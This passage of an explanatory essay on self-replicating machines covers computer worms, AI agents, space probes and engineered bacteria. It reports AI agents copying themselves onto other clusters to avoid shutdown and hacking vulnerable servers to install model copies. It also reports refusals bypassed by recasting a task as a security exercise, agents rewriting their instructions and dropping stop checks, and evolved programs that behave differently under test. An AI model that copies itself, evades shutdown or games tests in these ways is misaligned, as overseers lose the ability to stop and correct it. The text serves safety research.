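Freitas calculated what a thorough search for hostile machines would require. The Earth's organisms, excluding bacteria, contain about 3 × 10^26 cells. Spending 100 seconds inside each cell once a year would take 10^21 robots, which would together occupy 1,000 cubic metres and consume 10 gigawatts. They would find a milligram of hostile machines in a redwood tree within a tenth of a second.

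Finney pointed out that Freitas had matched this fleet, one of the most advanced applications of nanotechnology imaginable, against replicators less efficient than a plant. He argued that grey goo could have destroyed the world ten times over by the time anyone could build the fleet. A fairer comparison would be between an early replicator and early defences, and Freitas's satellites and sampling programmes are more relevant to that.

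Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, called in 2000 for limits on the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, as Ball recounts in *Techno-pipe dreams*. According to Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, Joy's essay introduced many watchdog groups to the dangers, and one of them demanded a moratorium on all nanotechnology research. Later in 2000, Joy replied to Freitas that a shield against grey goo seemed "so outlandishly dangerous that I can't imagine we would attempt to deploy it".

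Freitas and Merkle replied that giving up the research would be more dangerous. Like the Foresight Guidelines, they argued that a ban would leave development to those who ignored it, and they added that nobody would then have a defence. They quoted the law professor Glenn Reynolds, who blamed a British act of 1875 against private experiments with explosives and rockets for German missiles later falling on London, rather than British missiles on Germany. The comparison is loose, because the act did not prevent the British government from building rockets. Besides banning dangerous replicators, Freitas and Merkle wanted to regulate other machines according to risk and prepare layered defences, as cities do against fire. They noted that by 2003 Joy himself wanted to "give the good guys a head start".

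This is a good argument against banning research, but Joy objected to deploying the shield. Part of the answer is in the earlier paper, where Freitas wanted defenders that ideally do not copy themselves. Such a fleet could not multiply out of control, and it would shrink as its machines wore out. But 10^21 robots that enter living cells and destroy whatever they classify as hostile could do enormous harm if somebody altered the classification or the designers got it wrong. Freitas listed telling friend from foe among the subjects that still needed research.

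## Computer worms and AI agents that copy themselves

People have had to stop runaway programs, but never a runaway assembler. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without human help. It carries its own instructions, so every copy can make more copies.

*The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) traces the idea to the early 1970s, when an engineer at Bolt Beranek and Newman wrote Creeper, a program that moved between computers on the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. A later version sometimes copied itself as well. Another program, Reaper, moved through the network looking for copies of Creeper and logging them out. Reaper was a small working example of the predators that NASA's team later considered for runaway machines.

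### The worm at Xerox PARC

Shoch and Hupp worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, California, which had over 100 computers on one network. Most of the computers were idle at night, and Shoch and Hupp wanted to use them together as one large machine. Their worm ran on several computers, with a segment on each. Every segment stored the number of computers the worm should occupy and exchanged status reports with the others. When a computer dropped out, the remaining segments found an idle one and copied the program onto it.

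The worm could not take over a computer that was in use, and it contained no code for writing to disks. It did useful work, such as displaying a cartoon of the day, making wake-up phone calls and testing the network connections of up to 120 computers.

One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running as a test. By the next morning, dozens of computers had crashed. When they restarted one, the worm soon reloaded itself and the computer crashed again. They guessed that a copy of the program had been corrupted while moving between computers, so its start-up code no longer worked.

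The worm had a limit on its size, but the limit counted only working segments. Each new copy crashed before it could report, so the worm remained below its target size and moved on to the next computer. Von Neumann's constructor would behave similarly with a faulty description in its slot.

Shoch and Hupp couldn't tell which computers were still running the worm, and some were in locked rooms. They had prepared for a problem like this with a separate control program, which sent a message over the network that immediately stopped every running segment, whatever else it was doing. The worm left 100 crashed computers around the building, which people had to restart by hand because a crashed computer could not receive anything from the network.

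Shoch and Hupp's message worked because the segments that were still spreading could also still read it. If the corruption had damaged the code that received the message but spared the copying code, the segments would have kept spreading, like the lunar factory with the broken receiver.

A worm could also grow without corruption. Suppose it has two segments at opposite ends of a cable, and someone disconnects the middle. Each segment stops receiving messages from the other, treats it as failed and starts a replacement on another computer. When someone reconnects the cable, there are two worms on four computers.

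Shoch and Hupp made the segments exchange more information and programmed each segment to shut itself down if it kept failing to receive reports, on the assumption that it was the faulty one. They also wrote a "worm watcher", a program that monitored the network and could shrink or stop a worm that grew too large. Because the watcher was not part of the worm, an error in the worm's code was not copied into it. After the test period the worms ran without trouble until someone deliberately stopped them, in one case after more than a month.

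### The Morris worm

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm onto the internet on 2 November 1988. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit appeals court's ruling on his conviction, he wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in network security. He meant the worm to spread widely, use little computing time and escape notice.

Several copies on one computer would slow it down and attract attention, so the worm first checked whether a computer already had a copy and was supposed to copy itself only if it didn't. But Morris realised that other programmers could protect their computers by making them falsely report a copy, so he programmed the worm to copy itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported one.

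It is easy to see why this went wrong. Suppose that every computer on the network already has a copy, and that each copy checks one computer per round. Every answer is yes, and one in seven leads to a new copy. After k rounds the number of copies is:

N(k) = N(0) × (8/7)^k

The number doubles about every five rounds. With an exception for one yes in 70, it would still grow exponentially, doubling about every 49 rounds.

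Morris also relied on shutdowns to limit the worm, since each copy died when someone shut down its computer, typically every week or two. In the same simple model, shutdowns keep the number of copies steady only if each copy checks no more than about seven computers in its lifetime. The real worm checked far more often than Morris had expected, and computers around the country crashed or stopped responding.

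Morris had no way to send the worm a stop command. When he saw what was happening, he and a friend at Harvard anonymously sent programmers instructions for killing the worm and preventing reinfection, but the network was so clogged that the instructions arrived too late. Dealing with the worm cost each affected site between $200 and more than $53,000.

The court upheld his conviction and ruled that prosecutors had to prove he meant to enter the computers without authorisation, but not that he meant to damage them. Someone who releases a replicator on other people's machines may therefore be held responsible for a mistake in its copy limit.

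| | PARC worm | Morris worm |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on copying | A target number of computers | A check for an existing copy |
| Why the limit failed | Crashed copies did not count | The worm ignored one yes in seven |
| External stop | A message that every running segment obeyed | Advice to programmers, which arrived too late |
| What remained | 100 computers to restart by hand | A clean-up at each affected site |

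The PARC worm also had the advantage of running in one building, on computers whose users had agreed to host it and on a network its authors controlled. A stop message would have been harder to deliver on the internet of 1988, especially once the Morris worm had clogged it.

Even so, the worms differed mainly in what their creators wanted. Shoch and Hupp gave outsiders a way to stop their worm. Morris realized that outsiders could stop his by making a computer falsely report that it already had a copy, so he weakened the worm's copy limit to prevent this.

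### Whether AI agents can copy themselves

An AI agent consists of a language model, which is a large file of numbers known as weights, and a harness, the software that lets the model run commands on a computer. To copy itself, the agent has to put the weights, the harness and its written instructions on another computer powerful enough to run them, then start the copy.

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which tests the separate skills an AI agent needs to copy itself, such as obtaining computers and keeping a copy running. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. This measure is generous, since a model that succeeds in one attempt out of 14 on average would pass.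 RepliBench also did not require a model to perform all the steps in sequence. Albeu's Albanian news report *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së* adds that the models had trouble with identity checks and with keeping copies running for long.

### Copying under threat of termination

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested whether an agent would copy itself to avoid being shut down. They ran each agent as a service on a cluster, a group of computers managed together. They told the agent to keep its service available and to take "appropriate measures" if the number of running instances fell. An automated process then kept reducing that number.

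Starting more instances in the same group did not help, because the process removed those too. To succeed, the agent had to set up a separate group that the process did not touch. Of the 21 model variants, 18 started new instances in at least some trials, but only seven set up a separate group, and they did so in 10% to 70% of trials. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Started a new instance | Set up a separate group | Went beyond three instances |
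|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 40% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 100% | 0% | 70% |

In one failed trial, a Qwen model kept restoring its original group to nine instances as the process kept shrinking it. In another, Claude 3.7 Sonnet successfully set up a separate group, but then checked the original, found it still shrinking and created another group. The worm also kept copying that night at PARC because it was counting the wrong thing.

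These results reveal little about whether an AI wants to survive, because the agents had been told to keep the service running. The copies were also easy to control, since each was a new instance inside the same cluster, where an administrator could delete it. Most of the models date from 2025, so current ones would probably succeed more often. The laboratory's earlier experiments were more worrying, because a threat of shutdown could lead agents to try to replicate even though their instructions prohibited it.

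### Copying to another computer

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the nonprofit Palisade Research tested whether AI agents could, when instructed, break into a deliberately vulnerable server and install a working copy of a model there. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B copied itself in 33% of attempts and the larger Qwen3.5-122B in 19%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, compared with 6% for Opus 4, released nine months earlier.

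Claude has no access to its own weights, so it installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. That weaker model would have had to do any further copying.

In a longer test, Air and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a computer in Canada. It copied itself to a server in the United States. That copy made another in Finland, which made another in India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. The researchers then ended the experiment, although the last copy could have continued.

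Each copy in that chain made only one more, so the number of copies grew steadily rather than doubling. For a population to keep growing, each copy must produce more than one working copy, on average, before someone stops it. At a success rate of 33%, that takes more than three attempts per copy. An attempt takes 30 to 60 minutes and companies typically need 10 days to detect an intruder, so there would be enough time. Air and colleagues think finding enough servers that are both vulnerable and powerful enough would be harder.

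Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly, who compared the test servers to "soft jelly". He thought that even moderate monitoring would catch an agent that had to send 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every copy. Air and colleagues reply that such transfers are routine where people work with AI models. Both points seem right, and suggest that an agent would be easier to detect in an ordinary office than in a data centre.

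The models' refusals were a kind of embedded veto, because the safety training that produced them is stored in the weights and is copied with them. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 62% of its first runs. But the refusals were inconsistent, and the researchers could avoid them by describing the task as a security exercise. Anyone who has the weights can also remove the safety training.

### Small models on cheap devices

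Few computers can run models of that size, so the supply of powerful hardware limits how far they can spread. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026) examines how long this limit might last. Zhou and Freeman, who work at Anthropic, expected small models to be able to copy themselves in a simplified test by the end of 2026.

They first showed that cheap hardware can run a fairly capable model. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) reports that they divided a model with 26 billion parameters among 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. The model produced 0.39 tokens a second, or roughly 18 words a minute. Each box held a different part of the model, so switching off any box that had no spare would have stopped it.

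A separate test of the copying used eight simulated devices with no password protection. The open model GLM-5.2 spread to all eight in four of five trials and to seven in the other. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* points out that GLM-5.2 was far too large for the devices. It ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on each device. Switching off that server would have stopped the spread, so the experiment was closer to broadcast control than to a worm.

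In these experiments, only models too large to fit on the devices could reliably manage the copying. Zhou and Freeman expect this to change, and warn that there would then be "no centralized point to shut off".

### Copies that write their own instructions

A worm passes on the program it received, apart from copying errors. An AI agent can also write new instructions and pass those on. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* describes an Anthropic test in which instances of a small Qwen model left notes for their successors, and the success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation. This improvement did not require changing the weights, so a check that compared each copy's weights with the original would not have detected it. A check that also rejected new notes would have caught the change, but the agents would have lost what they had learned.

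An AI agent that copies itself can lose its safeguards more easily than a worm can. Suppose an agent's start-up program checks for a stop message every hour. A worm would lose such a check only if a copying error disabled it and left everything else working. An agent installing itself on an unfamiliar device has to write a new start-up program, and it might leave the check out because the model runs without it. If it then notes that the shorter program works, its successors may use that program too. Digital organisms and bacteria have evolved ways around limits by random mutation, but an agent could get around a limit in one generation, without intending to escape.

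The copies may also differ from each other. Air and colleagues found that their agents transferred files by several methods and set up each copy differently. Some downloaded the weights from a public website instead of copying them, although nobody had suggested this. Defenders often recognise a worm by features that all its copies share, and these copies would have fewer features in common.

Outsiders could in principle stop or redirect a runaway agent by putting instructions in text it reads, much as NASA's team feared that virus programs would redirect a factory. Liu and colleagues hid instructions in web pages and found that four models obeyed them at rates from 3% to 53%. But an agent can become less likely to obey such instructions. One of the agents had rewritten its own core instructions after 48 hours on a social network for AI agents. When the researchers gave the rewritten file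 to all four models, each obeyed the hidden instructions less often. Caution that protects an agent from criminals could also make it ignore a legitimate stop message.

### Switching off the copies

According to Albeu, engineers have so far contained misbehaving agents by switching the models off. That works while an agent depends on servers its developer controls. To rent other servers, an agent would usually need a way to pay and sometimes proof of identity. Matthew Gray, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks unauthorised copying may be more likely inside an AI company, which already has powerful servers and the software to run models. Cutting the power would still work there if the company noticed in time and no copies had left.

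Internet providers come closest to being able to shut down a worm on hijacked home devices. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that when providers quarantined customers infected with Mirai, a conventional worm, 92% of the infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74% among customers who were not notified. If infections among the quarantined customers fell at a constant percentage rate, they halved about every four days.

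Nairametrics' *Anthropic warns AI could self-replicate on smart TVs, ovens within months* (2026) gives Anthropic's estimate that an AI replicator might need one to two days to reach each new host. Cleaning devices at the Mirai rate would be too slow to reduce such a population. Quarantine would work better, because a device cut off from the network cannot infect others while it waits to be cleaned. But the provider has to find the device first, and an agent that produces 18 words a minute may not generate much traffic between copies.

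## Copy limits built into space probes, digital organisms and bacteria

Any limit on a self-replicating space probe's copying would have to be built into the first probe and passed on to all its descendants. Nobody could cut off a machine orbiting another star the way an internet provider can cut off an infected device. Stars in our part of the galaxy are about 5 light years apart, and if a probe reported a fault from that far away, it would get a reply ten years later. Once its descendants were 200 light years away, the exchange would take 400 years.

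### The dispute over interstellar probes

Such a probe would land on an asteroid or small moon, mine it, build several copies of itself and send them to further stars. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler used the idea to argue that humanity is alone in the galaxy. Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe* quotes his estimate that a machine of roughly human intelligence, with the rockets of the time, could explore or colonise the galaxy in less than 300 million years. The galaxy is many times older than that, so if anyone had built such a probe, its descendants should be here by now. According to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026), Tipler thought nothing could stop the probes from spreading.

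The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that a wise civilisation would never start building self-replicating probes. According to Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, they reasoned that a probe might mutate and escape any limit on its copying, and that its descendants might then turn all the matter in the galaxy into more probes. Science Frontiers reports that letters to a physics magazine had raised a similar worry in 1982, warning that radiation in space could alter a machine's programs and so change its objectives. The danger also depends on how fast the probes copy themselves, and Centauri Dreams notes that Sagan and Newman assumed a much higher rate than Tipler did.

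Tipler had already accepted that mutation was a danger, but he thought that engineers, who can plan ahead as evolution cannot, could design probes so that any mutated copy would never start working. Wiley suggests that a simple checksum might be enough. He also compares probes with cells. Filling the galaxy would take about 100 billion copies, while a human body undergoes about 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer. Because there are 100,000 times as many divisions as copies, he puts the risk of a runaway line of probes at about 1/100,000 of one person's risk of cancer, before counting any engineered safeguards.

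The comparison between runaway probes and cancer is shaky. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) objects that a probe would have complex software and many parts that each correspond to a cell. Runaway probes could also outlive the civilisation that built them, whereas a tumour dies with its host. Still, the 2013 paper agrees with Wiley that fear of mutation would not stop every civilisation from building probes, and Sagan and Newman's explanation works only if no civilisation builds them.

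Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested in 2005 that mutation might instead slow the probes down, because some mutants would start to prey on the others. Wiley doubts that the predators could catch enough of the original probes. The originals spread outwards at full speed from the start, while the predators begin later, from a single point, and also have to stop to copy themselves.

The apparent absence of self-replicating space probes is weak evidence about whether built-in copy limits work. We would expect to see no probes if nobody had built them, but also if somebody had and the limits worked.

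### A counter that shortens with each copy

*Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) bases a copy limit on one in human cells. Human chromosomes end in telomeres, stretches of DNA that carry no instructions for making proteins. A cell loses 50 to 200 DNA letters from its telomeres each time it divides. After about 50 divisions, the telomeres are too short for the cell to keep dividing.

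Ellery's machine would keep its instructions in magnetic core memory, an array of tiny magnetised rings. Spacecraft computers once used this kind of memory because it tolerates radiation well. The array ends in a tail of blank cells, one for each permitted round of copying. A round has four steps:

1. The machine physically removes one blank cell from its own tail.
2. A second counter sets the number of offspring for this round, normally two.
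3. The machine builds a blank memory for an offspring, with a tail as short as its own now is.
4. It copies the instructions into the new memory.

The machine repeats steps 3 and 4 for the second offspring. Once its tail has gone, it cannot carry out step 1, so it cannot begin another round. With a tail of three cells, the numbers work out as follows:

| Rounds completed | Cells left in each tail | Machines |
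|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 0 | 27 |

The total triples each round because every machine survives and makes two more. A tail of 13 cells therefore allows 3^13 machines, or about 1.6 million. For a galaxy, Ellery proposes 24 rounds, which by the same rule would give 282 billion probes. Ellery's figure of 424 billion matches the sum of all 24 totals, which counts the older probes more than once.

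Ellery prefers removing a real cell to changing a number in memory, because a single wrong bit can turn a small number into a huge one. But if the second counter sticks, the machine never finishes the round and goes on building offspring without shortening its tail again. Each offspring would still start with a shorter tail than its parent did, so there could be no more generations than planned, but the number of offspring could keep growing. A machine that built only one offspring per round would not need the second counter, but the population would take 20 or 21 rounds to reach 1.5 million instead of 13.

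Cancer cells get round the limit by rebuilding the tail. Ellery reports that 85 to 90% of human tumours produce telomerase, an enzyme that lengthens telomeres, and that most of the others copy telomeres from one chromosome to another. A self-replicating machine could also restore its tail, because it must be able to make memory cells. A faulty instruction that gave every new memory the full 13 cells would be enough to bypass the limit.

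As a last defence, Ellery would store a computer virus in the machine's memory and trigger it when the machine starts a third offspring in one round. The virus would overwrite the connection strengths of the neural networks that run the machine with values that make each network output only its own connection strengths, which should leave it useless for anything else. Setting the strengths to zero would be simpler, but tiny metal whiskers sometimes grow across gaps in circuits and might restore the connections. If the machine's offspring counter sticks, the virus helps only if another device is also counting. *The prospect of von Neumann probes* (2022), an editorial in the same journal, calls for further layers of protection that engineers have yet to explore.

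### Error-correcting codes

The counter is also useless if a copying error deletes the instructions for it. Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, would protect the instructions with error-correcting codes, which add extra bits so that a machine can find a wrong bit and restore it. The simplest code stores every bit three times and takes a majority vote. Suppose that each stored bit has a one in a million chance of being wrong. The vote goes wrong only if at least two of the three copies do, and the chance of that is about:

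3 × (10^-6)² = 3 × 10^-12

Ellery and Eiben suggest five copies, like the five computers on the Space Shuttle. Three of the five would then have to be wrong, and the chance of that is about 10 × (10^-6)³, or 10^-17.

These figures apply only if errors occur independently, but a burst of radiation can damage neighbouring cells together. Reed–Solomon codes, which spacecraft already use, handle bursts by treating a group of bits as one symbol. They also need less memory than storing full copies, which matters because core memory is bulky. At the density Ellery gives for the 1960s, the 272 billion bits that NASA's team estimated for its lunar seed would fill a cube about 65 metres on a side, without any spare copies.

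The probe would have to do all this correcting itself. Cotler and colleagues also distinguish self-correction from outside correction, in simulated grid worlds whose rules sometimes fail. If something outside the replicator corrects the entire grid, the replicator's survival is little evidence of its own robustness.

The code restores every bit to its original value, but the counter depends on a change with each copy. The tail therefore has to stay outside the protected text, where the code cannot restore it by mistake but also cannot repair it when it is damaged.

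Ellery and Eiben also propose kill switches that work by withholding scarce materials from machines on the Moon. Ellery thinks only the error-correcting codes are suitable for an interstellar probe. Even these may only slow evolution, since copying errors will eventually appear if the population grows past its limit. Ellery and Eiben warn that partial control is worse than none because it gives "an illusion of control where there is none". That seems too strong for a safeguard that catches most errors, but they are right to warn against relying on it alone.

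### Errors in the parts

Kowald (2016) argues in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* that a line of probes might die out even if its instructions are copied perfectly, because the tools that carry them out are imperfect. A slightly inaccurate cutter makes a slightly worse cutter for the next probe, which makes an even worse one. Biologists have studied the same problem in ribosomes, which make the proteins for new ribosomes. If the ribosomes' accuracy is below a certain threshold, each generation is worse than the last until protein production collapses. Above the threshold, where living cells normally operate, the error rate settles at a steady level.

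Kowald illustrates the collapse with a deliberately simple model. The condition S of a probe after n generations, and the time T it needs to copy itself, are:

S(n) = q^n

T(n) = k / (S(n) − 0.1)

Here q is the share of function that survives each copying, and k sets the overall speed. Kowald chose q = 0.95, a loss of 5% per generation, and k = 425, which makes the first copy take 500 years. Copying stops when S falls to 0.1. Since 0.95^45 is just under 0.1, the line ends after 45 generations.

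The probes' spread slows long before that. If they travel at 1% of the speed of light between stars 5 light years apart, they cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years and the next 100 in another 114,000. They never get beyond 225 light years.

Kowald accepts that engineers could build probes accurate enough to avoid this, but thinks they would have no reason to. Checking parts takes time and equipment, so a fairly inaccurate probe is the fastest to build. Its designers will also care more about results within their own lifetimes than about stars that the probes reach 40,000 years later. This is plausible for one civilisation, but it has to hold for all of them to explain why no probes are here. Sagan and Newman's explanation has the same weakness.

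In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, Ellery (2025) answers Kowald by pointing to error correction and copy limits. But a code that corrects wrong bits can't fix a worn cutter, so the probe would also have to measure its parts against a standard and reject the bad ones. Machinists have long used a similar process to make flat plates. They take three rough metal plates and repeatedly scrape them to fit one another in pairs, until all three are flatter than any of them was at the start. Accuracy need not decline between generations if the probe spends time on such work.

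The decline could not be used as a safety limit either. On the Moon, where the machines would not have to travel between stars, 45 doublings would produce 35 trillion of them. The decline would also affect safeguards, so a badly made counter might fail while the machine could still copy itself.

### Programs that passed the test and then sped up

Nobody has built Ellery's counter or a probe to carry it, so the best evidence on whether copy limits hold comes from replicators that already exist. One of the most instructive cases is an accident in a computer. Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and many colleagues describe it in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of anecdotes from researchers who work with evolving programs.

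The biologist and computer scientist Charles Ofria worked with Avida, a system in which small programs copy themselves with occasional random changes. Programs that perform certain calculations on the numbers they receive get more processing time, so they copy themselves faster. Ofria wanted to study evolution without any increase in copying speed. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment. The system deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent.

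The copying rate stayed level for a while, then began to rise again. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers, and that some programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Outside the test, where the numbers were different, these programs copied themselves faster than their ancestors.

A random change made copying depend on the input. The system deleted fast mutants without that change and kept those with it, so no program had to know that it was in a test. The test was meant to remove fast copiers, but it also favoured programs that copied fast only outside the test.

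Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mixture of inputs as the ordinary one. This helped, but the rate still rose because programs evolved that performed the useful calculations only some of the time. A mutant that performs them half the time, for example, has an even chance of looking slow during its single test. If it passes, it can use the faster method half the time from then on. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent while the programs were running and deleting any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

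Evolution is easier in Avida than in a lunar factory because Avida's programs are short, its generations take very little time, and the researchers deliberately make mutations frequent. Ofria's limit was also outside the programs, whereas Ellery's counter would be inside the machine. But an inspector who tests self-replicating machines before release would face the same problem if their instructions could vary. The method that finally worked requires watching the machines operate, which is impossible for a probe 200 light years away.

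Ellery and Eiben cite Avida experiments in which some self-copying programs could not evolve, because every possible mutation stopped them from copying themselves. They suggest that engineers might design machines with this property. Encrypting an assembler's plans has the same aim.

### Engineered bacteria

Bacteria are a harder test of built-in limits, because they make their own parts and live in the physical world. Biologists want to use engineered bacteria to treat disease and clean up pollution, and have tried two main ways to keep the bacteria from spreading.

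A kill switch is a gene for a poison that the cell makes only in the wrong conditions. In 2017 Finn Stirling and colleagues at Harvard described one called cryodeath, which responds to cold and kills gut bacteria when they leave a warm body. After ten days in the guts of mice, fewer than one in 100,000 bacteria escaped the switch. It kept working for at least 140 generations in the laboratory.

Keeping the switch working that long is difficult because any mutation that breaks the poison gene lets the cell survive. Such mutants may spread even before the switch is needed, because a switch that leaks a little poison slows the growth of every cell whose poison gene still works. NASA's team feared this kind of selection among lunar factories, and it takes days in bacteria.

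The other method makes bacteria depend on a nutrient that, unlike thymidine, does not exist in nature. Alexis Rovner and colleagues at Yale reported in 2015 that they had altered several essential enzymes in the gut bacterium E. coli so that they worked only if they contained a synthetic amino acid. Without it, a bacterium cannot make the enzymes and stops growing. They cultured about 10^11 cells without the amino acid, for 7 days on plates and 20 days in liquid, and found none that could grow without it.

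The US National Institutes of Health use a threshold of one escape in 10^8 cells. Cryodeath did not meet this threshold in mice, but the Yale strains met it easily. In another study from 2015, Ryan Gallagher and colleagues at Yale combined several safeguards and reduced escapes to below 1.3 in 10^12. If each of two safeguards fails in one cell in 10^5, both should fail in one in 10^10, unless a single mutation can disable them together.

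In 2025 another Yale team described Ochre, an E. coli strain with an altered genetic code. It needs only one of the usual three signals for ending a protein, and the team reassigned each of the other two to a different synthetic amino acid. A designer could use this to make a bacterium depend on both amino acids, so that it could not survive by finding a substitute for just one.

### How many would escape

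Whether one in 10^8 is safe depends on the number of cells:

expected escapes = population × escape rate

| Population | Escape rate of 1 in 10^8 | Escape rate of 1 in 10^12 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^6 cells, about a thousandth of a millilitre of dense culture | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| 10^12 cells, about a litre | 10,000 | 1 |
| 10^17 cells, a tank of 100,000 litres | 1 billion | 100,000 |

At the NIH threshold, a speck of culture would probably contain no escaped cells, but the large tank would contain a billion, any one of which could start a new population if it can survive outside.

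Laboratory tests cannot rule this out for very large populations. If a test of 10^11 cells finds no escapes, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10^11 (at 95% confidence). At that rate, the tank would contain 3 million escaped cells. The rates also apply only to the test conditions, and in soil or a gut, bacteria may pick up working genes from their neighbours.

The same calculation works for machines, although nobody knows what their escape rate would be. If the safeguard failed in one copy in 10^8, a population of 40 lunar factories would almost certainly have no failures. The 1.6 million machines that Ellery's 13-cell tail allows would have a 1.6% chance of at least one failure, and 282 billion probes would have about 2,800 failures. A copy limit therefore helps other safeguards by limiting how many chances they have to fail.

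### The argument that selection must win

Forrest Landry, a systems theorist, and Remmelt Ellen, who works on AI safety, think that no safeguard can hold indefinitely. Their argument concerns learning machines that can maintain and reproduce themselves without people, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Such machines keep changing, because they learn new programs and make new hardware.
2. Each change has physical effects on the surroundings, and no control system can track all of them.
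3. Changes whose effects help the machines to last or multiply become more common, whether or not anyone intended them.
4. Machines do best in conditions that would kill people. Making computer chips, for example, requires extreme temperatures and toxic chemicals.
5. Over time, selection therefore favours machines that make the Earth less habitable, and the controls correct too little of this to prevent it.

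On this view, machines could displace living things without wanting or planning to, just as feathers evolved without dinosaurs planning to fly. Landry and Ellen expect selection to gradually remove whatever designers built into the first machines, so it does not matter how friendly those machines are.

A critic of the argument agreed that this could happen but not that it was inevitable. Machines have not evolved the restraint that children inherit from their ancestors, but engineers could try to build it into them. People also maintain restraints for many generations against their material interest, as most Hindus do by not eating beef. Ellen answered that comparisons with human societies leave out what is special about self-sufficient machines, and that even a practical impossibility would be reason enough to restrict AI development. The critic thought the argument had established only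 practical difficulty.

The critic is right about that. Steps 1 to 4 are plausible, but step 5 depends on whether harmful variants appear faster than the controls find and remove them, and Landry and Ellen assert more than they prove about this. If removal is faster, the variants stay rare. Ofria's controls failed twice, then worked after he changed what he measured. The Yale bacteria were under strong selection to escape for 20 days, and none did. Both cases were far shorter than the indefinite period that Landry and Ellen consider, and machines that redesign themselves would produce far more variety. But a proof of impossibility would have to show that no control could ever keep up, and these examples show that some controls do for a while.

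### What exact copying changes

Selection requires inherited differences, and copying errors are one of the main sources of them. Bacteria cannot copy their DNA perfectly, but digital machines can come very close to copying their instructions without error. *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024) points out that von Neumann required his automaton to be able to pass on mutations, but that it would not evolve in its own grid world because nothing there causes mutations.

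Ellery and Eiben put the error rate for human DNA at about one letter in 10^8, and want their machine to make only one error in 10^15 bits. At that rate, about one in 3,700 copies of a description as long as that of NASA's lunar seed would still contain an error, and over 400 of 1.6 million machines would have faulty descriptions. Each machine could also compute a 256-bit checksum and discard any copy that did not match. The chance that a random error would leave the checksum unchanged is about one in 10^77, so even 282 billion probes would almost certainly never pass on a random copying error.

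That is a large difference from bacteria, and it supports Tipler against Sagan and Newman on random changes to the instructions. But the checking device still has to work, and a checksum does not protect against worn tools or a stuck counter.

Machines that learn are harder to keep identical. Ellery and Eiben propose fixing the connection strengths in their machine's neural networks so that it could not learn after it was built. But 3D printing never produces two circuits exactly alike, and each new network may need small adjustments before it works properly. A machine that can make those adjustments has some ability to change its own behavior, and Ellery and Eiben do not solve this problem.

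Exact copying also preserves the designer's mistakes. If the designer swapped two digits and gave the first machine a tail of 31 cells instead of 13, every copy would be exact and every checksum would match, but the limit would be 618 trillion machines.

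## Robot factories that build robot factories

In Philip K. Dick's 1955 story "Autofac", the designers of a network of automatic factories also chose a bad stopping rule. They built the factories during a world war to keep the survivors supplied. According to a reader's review on LibraryThing, the factories must run until human production can replace theirs. Too few people survive to produce that much, so the factories keep running and use up the planet's raw materials.

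Five years on, three men try to communicate with Dick's factories. They destroy a delivery, and the truck radios its factory and unloads an identical replacement. They receive a complaint checklist and write in a blank space that the product is "thoroughly pizzled", a meaningless phrase. The factory sends a machine that can talk but can't think in concepts, and the men fail to persuade it to shut the network down. Messages can pass in both directions, but only to handle complaints about the goods. NASA's team thought a machine that couldn't form concepts probably could not defeat its off switch. Dick's factories have no off switch, and the men can't explain to them why they should stop because the factories can't form concepts.

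The men then trick neighbouring factories into fighting over scarce materials. In the ruins of one, they find a hidden level that is still working and sending out metal seeds, each of which will build a miniature factory.

### A machine shop in a metal shed

Carl Feynman, an engineer who has worked on supercomputers, robots and AI, borrowed Dick's title for a machine he believes is now feasible. *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (Feynman, 2024) describes a metal shed that measures about a metre in each direction and weighs 50 kilograms. It contains a small lathe, a milling machine, a grinder, an oven for hardening steel and about a dozen other tools. A two-armed robot 30 centimetres tall does the machinist's work.

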